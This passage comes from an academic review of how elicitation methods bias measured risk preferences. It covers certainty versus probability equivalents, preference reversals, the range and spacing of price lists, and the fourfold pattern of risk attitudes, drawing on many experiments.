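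In this "dual" version, the participant starts with cash instead of a lottery. For example, the experimenter gives them $8.40 and names a prize of $12, but not the chance of winning it. The participant states the lowest chance of winning $12 for which they would give up the cash. A computer then draws a number between 0% and 100%. If the draw is higher than the stated chance, the participant swaps the cash for a lottery with the drawn chance of winning $12. Otherwise they keep the cash.

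As in the original procedure, the answer determines whether the swap happens but not its terms, so people do best by answering truthfully. For example, suppose someone finds a 70% chance of $12 exactly as good as the $8.40 but says 80%. If the draw is 75%, they keep the cash even though they would have preferred the lottery.

James tested the dual procedure on 28 students, with lotteries that paid $2 or nothing. Some rounds had a known right answer. For example, someone holding $2 in cash should demand a 100% chance of $2. In the first block, half of the answers in these rounds were within one percentage point of the right one. In the last block, 96% were, so people can learn the procedure.

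*Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) then compared it with the ordinary selling procedure. The 60 participants each made 90 decisions, one of which determined their pay. The main comparison used five pairs of lotteries, each pairing a likely $12 prize with an unlikely $40 prize. When participants priced the lotteries in dollars and later chose between them, 45.0% of the comparisons showed the usual reversal, in which a participant put a higher price on the $40 lottery but chose the $12 one. Only 2.7% showed the opposite.

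In the dual procedure, participants stated probabilities instead of prices. A participant might state what chance of $12 was as good as $8.40, and what chance of $40 was as good as $10. Later they chose between those two lotteries, which had been adjusted slightly to rule out exact ties. Choosing the lottery matched with $8.40 was a reversal, since $10 is better than $8.40. Across the five pairs, participants made reversals 27.3% of the time. Half of the participants were inconsistent on at least three pairs when they stated prices, but only a sixth were when they stated probabilities.

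This is a large improvement, but the two procedures are not fully comparable. In the dual procedure the experimenters decide which sum is larger, so each pair can reveal a reversal in only one direction. The improvement also vanished in the pair with the closest sums, $7.44 and $6.80, where 52% of participants chose inconsistently, compared with 53% with prices. The dual procedure changes both what people own at the start and the units in which they answer, so the change of units may not explain all of the improvement.

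Lists of probabilities may also be easier to answer consistently. Bruner (2009), in *Changing the Probability versus Changing the Reward*, gave 157 students at the University of Calgary two price lists. Each row offered a choice between a sure $5 and a lottery. In one list the lottery was a rising chance of $10, and in the other it was a 50% chance of a rising prize. A person who switches back and forth between the lottery and the money is either confused or close to indifferent. With the rows in ascending order, 3 of 106 students (2.83%) switched more than once in the probability list and 10 (9.43%) in the reward list. With the rows in random order, none of the other 51 students switched more than once in the probability list and 4 (7.84%) did in the reward list.

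In Bruner's reward list, the lottery's prize varies and the sure amount stays at $5, so the list does not measure certainty equivalents. *An Endowment Effect for Risk* (Sprenger, 2010) compares the two methods more directly. Of 70 students who completed lists of probabilities, 3 switched more than once, compared with 6 of 66 who completed lists of sure amounts. Those numbers are too small to be strong evidence of a difference, and clearer lists may remove it anyway. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) ticked the obvious answers at the top and bottom of each list and told participants that most people switch once. Fewer than 1% of responses then had multiple switches, whether the list varied sure amounts or probabilities.

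### A bias that changes direction

Fewer reversals need not mean less distortion. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, asked people to value a 70% chance of 24 Australian dollars and a 25% chance of 80. When people answered in money, the usual reversals appeared. When they stated an equally good chance of winning 160 Australian dollars, most of the reversals ran the other way. Collins and James ran a similar comparison with a reference prize of $80, using several pairs of lotteries:

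| Experiment | Units of the valuation | Chose the likely small prize, valued the unlikely large prize more | Chose the unlikely large prize, valued the likely small prize more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Loomes | Money | 50.2% | 0.8% |
| Butler and Loomes | Chance of A$160 | 5.2% | 18.0% |
| Collins and James | Money | 45.0% | 2.7% |
| Collins and James | Chance of $80 | 15.7% | 16.0% |

The balance in the last row hides a pattern like the one Butler and Loomes found. In the pair whose larger prize was $70, close to the reference prize of $80, the opposite reversals outnumbered the usual ones, 35% to 7%.

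Butler and Loomes also asked people for the range of answers they felt unsure about. The range was wider for the unlikely large prize when people answered in money, and wider for the likely small prize when they answered in probabilities. People had no financial reason to report these ranges carefully, so Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, looked for the same pattern in paid choices. Their 138 students repeatedly compared two lotteries, a 25% chance of £40 and a likely prize of £10, with the same sure sums and the same chances of £60. Choices about the likely £10 were less noisy than choices about the £40 lottery when the alternative was a sure sum, and noisier when it was a chance of £60. This fits Shubatt and Yang's prediction that people value an option more precisely in units that it resembles.

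Shubatt and Yang show that a method can remove the overall tendency towards reversals and still give a misleading picture of risk attitudes. In their valuation experiments, this tendency disappeared when people stated probability equivalents. But those answers also produced probability weighting in reverse, with small chances apparently underweighted and large ones overweighted. They cite Feldman and Ferraro (2024) for the same inconsistency between the methods. If people really treated a 5% chance as larger than it is, they should do so whichever question the experimenter asks. At least one of the two weighting patterns must therefore be partly due to the method.

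Shubatt and Yang found a similar result for delayed payments. When people state the immediate sum that is as good to them as a later payment, they usually seem impatient about short delays and much more patient about long ones, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. This pattern also reversed when participants stated a delay instead of a sum. A special attitude to probability could not explain this reversal.

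Another, simpler weakness of probability lists is that some people may pick a row without much thought. Vieider (2016), in *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion*, discusses a list that offers a sure 150 rupees against a rising chance of winning 450. A person who cares only about expected value should switch to the lottery when the chance reaches one third. Someone who switches at random will do so at about 55% on average, and so will look very risk averse. Among 865 people in rural Karnataka, India, who answered for real money, the average probability equivalent was 53%. Even a minority of random answers would have raised this average, though it doesn't show that most people answered at random.

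Lists of sure amounts have the same weakness. If the lottery is worth a third of the top amount, random switching makes people appear risk-seeking. Random switching therefore creates a gap between the two methods whenever sensible answers would be low on both scales.

### The sure amount as a reference point

Noise may not be the whole explanation. Sprenger develops Hershey and Schoemaker's idea using the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory that people care both about money itself and about gains and losses relative to what they expect. In this theory, losses count λ times as much as gains of the same size. Sprenger assumes that people completing a list come to expect the option that stays fixed from row to row.

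In a probability list the sure amount stays fixed. Take a sure $10, a prize of $30 and a λ of 3.4. Winning is worth $30 plus a gain of $20, or 50 in all. Losing brings no money and a loss of $10, which counts as −34. The person will accept a chance q when

50q − 34(1 − q) = 10,

which gives q = 0.52. Without the extra weight on losses, the answer would be 0.33.

In a list that measures a certainty equivalent, the lottery stays fixed, so the person expects either $30 or nothing. Taking a sure $15 instead of a 50% chance of $30 means falling short of the $30 half the time. Keeping the lottery also disappoints the person when they hoped for $30 and get nothing. In this model, these disappointments cancel when the sure amount equals the lottery's expected value. People should therefore look risk-neutral in certainty equivalents, however much they dislike losses, and cautious in probability equivalents.

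Sprenger tested this prediction on 136 students at the University of California, San Diego. About half valued lotteries in sure amounts, and the rest valued sure amounts in probabilities. The instructions called the alternatives only "Option A" and "Option B", to avoid suggesting ownership or trade. Among the 122 students who switched once in every list, the median certainty equivalents were close to expected value, while the probability equivalents indicated marked risk aversion. The odds of a risk-averse answer were between 3.2 and 3.8 times as high among students who gave probability equivalents as among those who gave certainty equivalents.

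A pull to the centre would make probability equivalents too high for small sums and too low for large ones. The reference-point model would instead make them too high for all sums, most of all for those in the middle of the range, and Sprenger's median answers followed this pattern. That result is hard to reconcile with the reversed weighting that Shubatt and Yang report, unless both effects are present and their relative strength depends on the experiment.

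A weakness of the reference-point account is that it explains the gap only if people come to expect the fixed option simply because it is fixed. In its strictest form, the theory requires people to expect what they will in fact choose, and it then predicts no difference between the methods. Sprenger tried to strengthen students' attachment to the fixed option by stapling miniature banknotes to some answer sheets, so that they had to hold the notes while making the first few choices, but this had virtually no effect on the gap.

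Vieider tests the account more stringently. People in the Karnataka sample first valued a 50% chance of 450 rupees, and their average certainty equivalent was 215 rupees, close to the expected value of 225. Vieider then used each person's answer as a sure amount and asked what chance of 450 rupees was equally good. Consistency would have led to answers of about 50%, as would random switching or a pull to the centre, but the average answer was 62%. Coarse steps in the lists could explain part of the excess, because Vieider used the first sum that each person had accepted, which may have been somewhat more than the lottery was worth to them.

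What people own at the start also seems to affect their answers. In the ordinary selling procedure, James's participants asked for more than the lottery's expected value. In the dual procedure, where they started with cash, they demanded a chance of winning that was too high by about five percentage points on average. James also had participants act as insurers, who could accept a fixed premium in return for paying out whatever the lottery yielded. Their answers were closer to risk neutrality, and the difference between the two new procedures shrank with practice. A reluctance to give up what they start with would explain why people look risk-seeking in the selling procedure and risk-averse in its dual.

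### When both options are risky

If sure amounts cause the trouble, experimenters could leave them out. Andreoni and Sprenger did so with what they call an uncertainty equivalent. A lottery pays $10 with probability p and otherwise $30, and the participant states the chance q of $30, with nothing otherwise, that is equally good. If the utility of nothing is zero, expected utility theory implies

q = 1 − p(1 − u($10) ÷ u($30)).

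q should fall in a straight line as p rises. This holds for any utility function, so a bend in the line would be evidence against the theory itself.

Andreoni and Sprenger put 24 such questions to 76 students, with three pairs of prizes, along with seven ordinary certainty equivalents. The answers lay close to a straight line except near p = 1, where the lottery becomes a sure thing and expected utility failed for about 40% of the students. For example, some demanded a higher chance of $30 in place of a sure $10 than in place of a 95% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of $30, even though the second option is plainly better. The average answer also rose slightly, from 53.8% to 54.1%, when it should have fallen. The students who made such errors also produced the usual probability weighting in the certainty equivalents. Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people have a special preference for certainty,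 and that economists mistake it for probability weighting.

That conclusion may be too strong. When the prizes were $10 and $50, the line did not bend noticeably. When Sprenger repeated the questions with miniature banknotes stapled to the sheets, nobody ranked the worse option above the better one, which suggests that the students who had done so earlier had misread the question rather than having a settled taste for certainty. A straight line does not prove that the answers are free of bias either, because the line would stay straight if a bias shrank every answer towards 50% by the same proportion. But a bias that uniform cannot have been strong, because the average answer was 95% when the lottery offered a 95% chance of $30. The 0.7 rule used earlier as an illustration would have brought it down to about 83%.

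Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, compared five methods of measuring utility, using imaginary health outcomes instead of money. Sixty-five economics students at the University of Murcia answered one method per session, with at least a week between sessions. In the first session, students stated what chance of living a given number of years in full health, with death otherwise, was as good as living the same number of years in poorer health. In the second, they stated how many years in poorer health were as good as that lottery. If their answers had been consistent, students who began with 13, 24 and 38 years of the milder condition would have returned to those numbers, but their median answers were 17, 27 and 42. As in Hershey and Schoemaker's experiments, people valued the lottery more highly when they stated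 a sure outcome than when they stated a probability.

A third method kept the sure outcome but varied the number of healthy years in the lottery. The last two methods replaced the sure outcome with a 35% chance of that outcome and death otherwise. Students then adjusted either the chance of full health or the number of healthy years until they judged the two lotteries equally good.

These last two methods agreed well. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, both give a value of 0.46 from the median answers about 13 years of the milder condition, while the ordinary probability equivalent gives 0.58. The methods with two lotteries were also more stable. If the value of a health state does not depend on how long it lasts, the probability answers should be the same for 13, 24 and 38 years. The ordinary probability equivalent rose from 58% to 72%, while the version with two lotteries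 stayed at 16% or 17%.

However, the agreement between the last two methods depends on assuming that every extra year of life is equally valuable. When Bleichrodt and colleagues instead let later years count for less under expected utility, all the differences between the two methods became statistically significant. None of the theories they tried could fully explain the answers from all five methods.

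Vieider's evidence is the most awkward for the idea that removing the sure option removes the inconsistency. It began as a reply to Callen and colleagues (2014), who had worked in Afghanistan and, in *Violence and Risk Preference*, reported that people were far more cautious when one option was certain. Vieider repeated their two lists in Karnataka and added another without a sure amount. Each list yields a utility for 150 rupees, on a scale where nothing is 0 and 450 rupees is 1:

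| Option that people compared with a rising chance of 450 rupees | Average utility of 150 rupees |
|---|---|
| 150 rupees for sure | 0.53 |
| 50% chance of 150 rupees, 50% chance of 450 | 0.33 |
| 50% chance of 150 rupees, otherwise nothing | 0.71 |

The first two rows reproduce the Afghan pattern and by themselves seem to show a taste for certainty, but people looked most cautious in the last list, which offered nothing certain. Random switching can explain the order of all three results. In the list with the 50–50 lottery, only answers of 50% or more make sense, so a careless answer of 55% implies a utility of 0.1. In the last list, only answers up to 50% make sense, and careless answers imply a high utility. The agreement other researchers found between risky options may therefore depend on where the sensible answers fell on the scale.

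### Which method is right?

Experimenters can show that certainty equivalents and probability equivalents differ by comparing the answers of similar people, and the evidence for a difference is strong. To show that one method is right, they also need a standard that does not depend on either. The usual candidate is agreement with direct choices, which favours probability equivalents in Collins and James's data. Collins and James warn against reading too much into that result, because probability equivalents may agree with choices by sharing the same errors.

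Their checks on basic rationality give some support for the warning. A larger sum should have a higher probability equivalent than a smaller one, and a lottery with a better chance of the same prize should have a higher price. On average across the pairs that allow such a check, about 24% of the probability equivalents were in the wrong order, compared with 18% of the prices. The questions with one obviously correct answer gave mixed results. Ignoring misses of a cent or a percentage point, 30% of participants failed both when they stated probabilities, against 17% when they stated prices. But more participants also passed both when they stated probabilities, 50% against 38%.

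Collins and James also estimated each person's risk aversion twice, once from certainty equivalents and once from probability equivalents. The two estimates had a rank correlation of −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero. If both methods measured the same trait and one merely added a constant bias, the people who were more cautious by one method would also have been more cautious by the other. The two estimates of how noisily each person answered had a correlation of 0.64.

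## Experiments that change the range and spacing of the answers on offer

Certainty equivalents and probability equivalents differ in their units, in which option stays fixed and often in where the sensible answers lie on the scale, so a gap between them could have several causes. A simpler experiment keeps the lottery and the units the same and changes only the available answers. Someone who knows what a lottery is worth should report the same value each time, or the nearest one on offer.

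### Choosing from four prices

The idea for these experiments came from research on hearing. In 1954 the psychologist W. R. Garner asked people whether various tones were more or less than half as loud as a 90-decibel tone. Each group put the halfway point at about the middle of the range it heard, which was about 60 decibels for people who heard tones between 55 and 65 decibels and about 80 for people who heard tones between 75 and 85.

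Stewart, Chater and colleagues (2003), in *Prospect Relativity*, adapted this experiment to lotteries. Fourteen students at the University of Warwick wrote down what each of 20 lotteries was worth to them. Sixteen other students then valued the same lotteries by picking from four amounts. Eight of them saw only amounts below the first group's average, and the other eight saw only amounts above it. The first group valued a 60% chance of £400 at £142.90 on average, and the later students could choose from these amounts:

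| Set | Amounts on offer |
|---|---|
| Low | £60, £80, £100, £120 |
| High | £160, £180, £200, £220 |

Both groups chose the four positions in much the same proportions, favouring the middle ones. Each amount in the high set is £100 more than the amount in the same position in the low set, so if the choices for this lottery followed the overall pattern, the two groups' average valuations differed by about £100.

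Some gap was unavoidable, because nobody with the low set could answer more than £120. Stewart and colleagues therefore looked at how often people picked the two amounts closest to the first group's average, which were £120 in the low set and £160 in the high set. Anyone with a fixed value above £110 should pick £120 from the low set, and anyone with a fixed value below £170 should pick £160 from the high set. Every possible value meets at least one of these conditions, so if the two groups have similar tastes, the two shares must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be half or more. Across the 20 lotteries, the highest amount in the low set and the lowest amount in the high set were each picked by significantly less than half of their group.

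People choosing between lotteries were affected too. In another experiment, 91 people each picked one lottery to play from a menu. The full menu had ten lotteries, from a 50% chance of £50 to a 95% chance of £5, with the actual winnings scaled down to £2 at most. Of the 30 people who saw the full menu, 19 chose a 70% chance of £30 or something safer. When the 70% chance was the safest lottery on the menu, 5 of 31 people chose it and the rest took more risk. Asking for choices instead of numerical valuations therefore doesn't remove the effect, at least when people choose from several options at once.

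Stewart and colleagues explain these results with range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by its position among the items in view. If x_i is the i-th smallest of n amounts, its subjective value is

S(x_i) = c · (i − 1) ÷ (n − 1) + (1 − c) · (x_i − x_1) ÷ (x_n − x_1).

The first term is the amount's rank, the second is its place in the range, and c is the weight on rank. £80 in the low set and £180 in the high set both score one third, whatever the value of c. The more cautious a person is, the lower the score they look for, but each person picks the amount at the same position in either set.

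People may also take the amounts as a hint. If they assume the experimenter chose amounts to suit most participants, someone who likes risk slightly more than average could sensibly pick an amount slightly above the middle. Stewart and colleagues cite survey research by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz in which the range of answers on offer stopped mattering once people heard that the scale was being tested. They suggest repeating the lottery experiments with ranges set by a roulette wheel, since a random range gives no hint.

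### The middle row of a price list

Range-frequency theory also predicts that spacing matters when the highest and lowest amounts stay the same, because adding small amounts to a list raises the rank of the larger ones. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of spacing on 550 people online in *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*. The compromise effect in the title is the tendency to favour the middle option in a set.

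Each participant completed 64 price lists of seven rows each. In one list, the lottery paid $100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise $50, so its expected value was $55. The sure amounts ran from $57.00 in the top row to $53.60 in the bottom row for everyone, but the five amounts in between were evenly spaced for one group, crowded towards the top of the range for two groups, and crowded towards the bottom for another two. A person who always switched in the middle row would look risk-seeking with some of these lists and risk-averse with others.

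The researchers used the choices to estimate a standard model of risk attitudes, in which the utility of a gain x is proportional to x^(1 − r). A person with r = 0 values money in proportion to its amount, and a higher r means more risk aversion. *Controlling for Compromise Effects Debiases Estimates of Preference Parameters* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, reports how the estimates changed with the spacing. In the lists that could lead to real payments, which involved only gains, r rose from about 0.27 when the amounts were crowded towards the top of the range to about 0.44 when they were crowded towards the bottom. Without probability weighting, a 50% chance of $100 would be worth $39 at the first value of r and $29 at the second. In the full data, the estimated weight of losses relative to gains fell from 1.75, which suggests a marked dislike of losses, to 1.06, which suggests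 almost none.

Sprenger's reference-point account cannot explain these differences, because the fixed option was the same in every version of a list. The differences fit Shubatt and Yang's model, in which someone who cannot tell where a lottery's value falls among the sure amounts switches in the middle row on average.

To correct for the compromise effect, Beauchamp and colleagues added a term for each row's position. In their model, a person takes the sure amount in row i when

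(U(sure amount) − U(lottery)) ÷ σ + c_i > ε.

σ determines how much a difference in utility matters, and ε is random noise that varies from one list to the next. The term c_i depends only on the row. If it is positive near the top, where the sure amounts are largest, and negative near the bottom, people become more likely to switch near the middle. The estimates followed this pattern. Switching at the middle row implies a different risk attitude in different lists, so the tendency to switch near the middle can be estimated separately from risk attitude.

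In the paid lists, a position in the top row influenced choices as much as a 20% cut in the lottery's value would have, and a position in the bottom row as much as a 22% increase. Participants marked only the two rows around their switching point and the computer filled in the rest, which may have exaggerated the effect by drawing attention to that point.

With the correction, the estimates depended much less on the spacing. The estimate of r for paid gains rose by about 0.01 from one spacing to the next, instead of 0.04, and the trend in loss aversion shrank by about two-thirds. However, the standard error of the corrected trend in r was 0.018, so that trend may not have shrunk at all.

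### Logarithmic and linear spacing

In their influential 1992 study of probability weighting, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used logarithmic spacing, in which each amount is a fixed multiple of the one before. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2020) argue in *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* that this spacing produced the fourfold pattern the study reported.

For a lottery with a top prize of £400, a logarithmic scale might offer £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20, £54.20, £147.30 and £400. A 1% chance of £400 has an expected value of £4, so five of the seven amounts are above it. A 99% chance has an expected value of £396, and six of the seven are below it. Kusev and colleagues compared this scale with a linear one, which had three evenly spaced amounts on either side of each lottery's expected value and one amount equal to it. Their 240 British participants chose between a lottery and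 one sure amount at a time, and everyone answered on both scales. Half of the participants faced gains and half faced losses. The average share of valuations that counted as risk-averse was:

| | Logarithmic scale, chances of 1–25% | Logarithmic scale, chances of 50–99% | Linear scale, all chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 31% | 82% | 87% |
| Losses | 68% | 19% | 21% |

The logarithmic scale reproduced the fourfold pattern. On the linear scale, people looked risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses, whatever the probability. Changing the scale therefore reversed people's apparent attitude to risk at small probabilities but not at large ones.

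Kusev and colleagues go too far in concluding that the fourfold pattern is an artefact of logarithmic spacing, because the students in Khaw and colleagues' experiment showed the pattern when they set their bids with a slider. Kusev and colleagues' experiment also changed both the range and the spacing of the answers on offer. For a 1% chance of £400, the linear scale ran only from £0.40 to £7.60.

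The scoring is also a problem, because the researchers set each certainty equivalent halfway between the lowest amount a person accepted and the highest amount they refused. Someone who values a 25% chance of £400 at £60 is risk-averse, since its expected value is £100. On the logarithmic scale, this person would refuse £54.20 and accept £147.30, so they would be scored at £100.75 and classed as risk-seeking. Someone who values a 90% chance of £400 at £380 is risk-seeking, since its expected value is £360. They would refuse £147.30 and accept £400, so they would be scored at £273.65 and classed as risk-averse. Part of the reversal may therefore come from rounding on a coarse scale, without any change in how people judged the lotteries.

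The results on the linear scale also show that something besides a pull to the centre influences valuations. The middle amount was the expected value, so a pull to the centre alone should have made valuations risk-averse about as often as risk-seeking, but 87% of the valuations of gains were risk-averse.

### Is there a neutral scale?

In all of these experiments the researchers decided who saw which scale, so the scale must have caused at least part of the difference in the measured valuations. It is much harder to say which scale gives the right answer. An evenly spaced list still has a middle row, and Beauchamp and colleagues point out that none of their five versions was free of the compromise effect. To put the middle row in the right place, an experimenter would need to know what the lottery was worth to the person, which is what the list is supposed to measure. Centring the scale on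 the expected value puts the middle in the right place only for risk-neutral people. An open question removes the listed amounts, but people may still come up with their own starting point.

A statistical correction recovers the true value only if a true value exists and the distortion takes the form that the model assumes. In the 2015 version of their paper, Beauchamp and colleagues state that they assume stable preferences exist. Stewart and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that their results give reason to doubt that people have an internal scale of value for lotteries. The psychologist Donald Laming had similarly argued from Garner's experiment that people have no internal scale of loudness. Even so, the answers from Stewart and colleagues' participants were not arbitrary, because the open valuations rose with both the prize and the chance of winning it.

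Switching from money to probabilities may not remove the influence of the answers on offer, because a scale of probabilities can also shift people's responses. Stewart and colleagues describe a study by Paul Slovic and John Monahan in which lay people and mental health professionals estimated the chance that a psychiatric patient would harm someone within three years. The average estimate was 44% when the options ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and 12% when most of the options were small. These estimates were judgements of likelihood rather than probability equivalents.

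### Payment, experience and wider scales

Payment does not remove the effect. In one of Stewart and colleagues' experiments, participants picked one of four ways to divide a sum into a sure amount and a lottery prize, knowing that another person would take the better option and leave them the other. If both people have the same attitude to risk, a participant does best by making the two options equally good. Participants spent 30 to 60 minutes on the task, compared with about five minutes in the unpaid experiments. They preferred the ends of each set to the middle, but they picked the amounts closest to the free-choice average less than half the time. Only 19 people took part in this comparison, and the most they could win was £4.

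Beauchamp and colleagues found that the row terms in their model were smaller for the paid lists about gains than for the unpaid lists about losses. Payment could explain the difference, but the paid lists also came first, when people were less tired. The effect was no smaller in the paid lists when converted into money.

None of these studies trained people with feedback, so they provide little evidence about whether practice helps. When Stewart and colleagues showed each person a mixture of low and high sets, the effect weakened, probably because people tried to keep their answers consistent, but it did not disappear. In another experiment, 14 people valued 100 lotteries with no amounts to choose from, and the value of one lottery had no effect on the answer to the next. This suggests that the answers on offer matter more than the lotteries people have just seen, although expectations built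 up over a whole session might still matter.

Stewart and colleagues also cite Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), who presented the same lotteries alongside either mostly poor or mostly good ones. The prices people would pay for these lotteries hardly changed, but their attractiveness ratings, which are closer to an annotator's score from 1 to 5, changed significantly.

Wider spacing did not reliably help either. Stewart and colleagues tested it on 60 professionals at a conference. Fifteen chose from amounts equal to 10–40% of a lottery's expected value, and another fifteen from amounts equal to 60–90% of it. Both groups favoured similar positions in their lists, so their average valuations differed by roughly half of the expected value. The other 30 people, whose amounts were half as far apart, showed the same effect. But one of the wider sets still lay entirely below the other, and none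 of these studies extended a list equally in both directions around the same middle.

Experimenters can also follow a coarse list with a finer one that covers only the interval in which the person switched. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences Using Field Experiments*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2004) report that their refined price lists drew more precise answers from Danish adults and reduced framing effects. Beauchamp and colleagues avoided two-stage lists because people can answer dishonestly in the first stage to get better offers in the second.

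The order of the rows also affects the answers. *Elicitation bias in Multiple Price Lists* (Holden, Tione and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 906 farmers in rural Malawi. Going through a list row by row from the top or the bottom significantly biased the switching point, compared with starting at a random row. *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation* reports significant order effects in South Africa and recommends randomising the format, then using a statistical model to detect and correct the bias.

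## Experiments that compare valuations with direct choices

When people choose directly between a gamble and a sum of money, they don't have to state a number, so a response scale can't shift their answers. If the scale causes the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, the pattern should weaken in direct choices, but if the pattern comes from how people feel about small and large chances, it should appear in choices as well as in prices.

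### Prices and choices for the same gambles

Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, compared choices with stated prices among 128 students at the University of New Mexico. Each gamble had a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of winning or losing $20. In the choice task, students picked either the gamble or its expected value, for example a 10% chance of $20 or a sure $2. In the pricing task, they stated the most they would pay to play a gamble with a gain, or to avoid one with a loss. Both tasks used real money, and the pricing task used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure.

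In the main experiment, 32 students priced the gambles first and 64 made choices first. Their first answers show how each task worked before the other could influence it:

| Gamble | Expected value | Average price | Share whose prices favoured the gamble | Share who chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $20 | $2 | $4.90 to play | 64% | 50% |
| 80% chance of winning $20 | $16 | $12.20 to play | 11% | 56% |
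| 10% chance of losing $20 | −$2 | $5.70 to avoid | 20% | 69% |
| 80% chance of losing $20 | −$16 | $12.60 to avoid | 84% | 41% |

The fourth column counts the students whose price implied that they preferred the gamble to its expected value, plus half of those whose price equalled the expected value. The average prices follow the fourfold pattern in every row, but the choices don't. Only the 69% differs significantly from an even split, and it goes against the pattern. Ten of the 32 students who began with prices showed the full pattern. Four of the 64 who began with choices did, which is the number expected if they had chosen by tossing coins.

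Harbaugh and colleagues describe the choices as indistinguishable from random. Careful students could also have chosen this way if they cared only about expected value, because they would have found the two options equally good. With 64 students, the experiment could also have missed a mild preference, but not preferences as strong as those the prices implied. If students really thought an 80% chance of $20 was worth only about $12, few would have turned down a sure $16 to play it, yet more than half did.

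After both tasks, students laid out all twelve decisions side by side and could change any of them, but the two patterns remained. Harbaugh and colleagues then ran another version with 32 new students, who chose whether to give up the expected value in return for the gamble, which made the choice more like a purchase. The students could also say that they had no preference, though few did. None of the 32 showed the full fourfold pattern in their choices, but the pattern returned when they priced the same gambles afterwards.

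Harbaugh and colleagues offer one explanation that is close to a pull to the centre. People who are unsure how to price a gamble might start about halfway between its best and worst outcomes and move towards the more likely one. If that leads them to price a 10% chance of $20 at $5, they will seem to like risk when the $20 is a gain and dislike it when the $20 is a loss. The complexity of the pricing procedure might also explain the pattern, as might the limited range of random prices, which leaves little room for error below a low value or above a high one. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

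### One choice, alone and in a list

Although a price list consists entirely of direct choices, people can choose differently in a list than when they see the same choice alone. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018) tested this with 571 online workers in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*. Some chose between a sure $3 and an 80% chance of $4. Others completed a list of 26 rows, each offering a sure $3 or a chance of $4 that fell from 100% in the first row to 50% in the last. Row 11 was the same choice the first group saw. The gamble was chosen by 23% of those who saw the choice alone and 45% of those who saw it in the list.

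The researchers also halved all the chances, so that people chose between a 50% chance of $3 and a 40% chance of $4. The riskier option was chosen by 30% of people who saw the choice alone and 38% of those who saw it in the list. This difference was not statistically significant.

Freeman and colleagues attribute the result to the way lists pay out. Suppose someone prefers a 90% chance of $4 to a sure $3, but prefers the sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4. If a list contains both choices and one is picked at random to count, taking the gamble in the first row already creates a 5% chance of getting nothing. Choosing the $3 in the second row then no longer guarantees a payment, so it loses some of its appeal to a person who values certainty for its own sake. The list with halved chances offered no certain payment to begin with.

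A tendency to switch near the middle of the list would also have increased risk-taking. Row 11 is above the middle, so a person who switched at random would take the gamble there 59% of the time, and mixing random answers with considered ones would raise the share taking the gamble above 23%. The same mixture should have raised the share in the other list by nearly as much, but it rose by only 8 points. The increase in risk-taking also fits poorly with Sprenger's reference-point account, which predicts extra caution when a sure amount stays fixed down a list.

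Freeman and Mayraz (2018), in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, varied the payment rule and the presentation separately in a larger experiment. They also found that people took more risks when a choice between a safe prize and a gamble was part of a list. A working paper by Bouchouicha, Oprea, Vieider and Wu (2026), *Cognitive Frictions and Canonical Patterns in Risk-Taking*, attributes such gaps to noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues summarise its explanation as being that people have stable preferences but perceive value imprecisely, and that this imprecision affects single choices and lists differently because the two tasks make different demands. They add that the paper's experiments support this account.

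### Sure payments that look like lotteries

If the fourfold pattern comes from the difficulty of putting a number on a gamble, it may also appear when the task is just as difficult but involves no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes contained $25 each and the other 90 were empty. Under one payment rule, participants received the contents of a randomly chosen box, so they had a 10% chance of $25. Under the other, they received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which was a certain $2.50. Oprea calls this riskless version a mirror of the lottery.

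A mirror has a correct value. This one is worth $2.50, so anyone who values it at more is making a mistake that can lose them money. Yet when 184 people used price lists to value lotteries and mirrors, they overvalued the mirrors of lotteries with a small chance of a gain and undervalued the mirrors of those with a large chance. For losses, they did the reverse. This fourfold pattern was, on average, 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People who showed the classic patterns more strongly in one task also tended to in the other (correlation 0.62), and only 14% of participants showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors.

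Making the arithmetic easier, for instance by using 4 boxes instead of 100, changed little. Among 113 university students who had more training and five times the incentives, the pattern was weaker in both tasks, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. In another version, 100 people stated their values through the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure instead of a price list. This changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and in the same way for mirrors and lotteries.

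Oprea's results suggest that people may produce the fourfold pattern whenever they have to condense several pieces of information into one number, even when they face no gamble. An annotator does this when scoring a response from 1 to 5, which requires weighing its accuracy against its clarity and length. If the pattern were purely an attitude to risk, it would have no bearing on such scores. The comparison is only an analogy, since a mirror has a correct value in dollars and a rating has no such standard.

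### Did people understand that there was no risk?

Critics soon questioned whether Oprea's participants had understood the task, because about 75% had made at least one mistake in the training questions. When Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu excluded these participants, the pattern in mirrors seemed to disappear from the median answers. Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the pattern remains in the average answers of the other participants, and that the median summarises these data badly.

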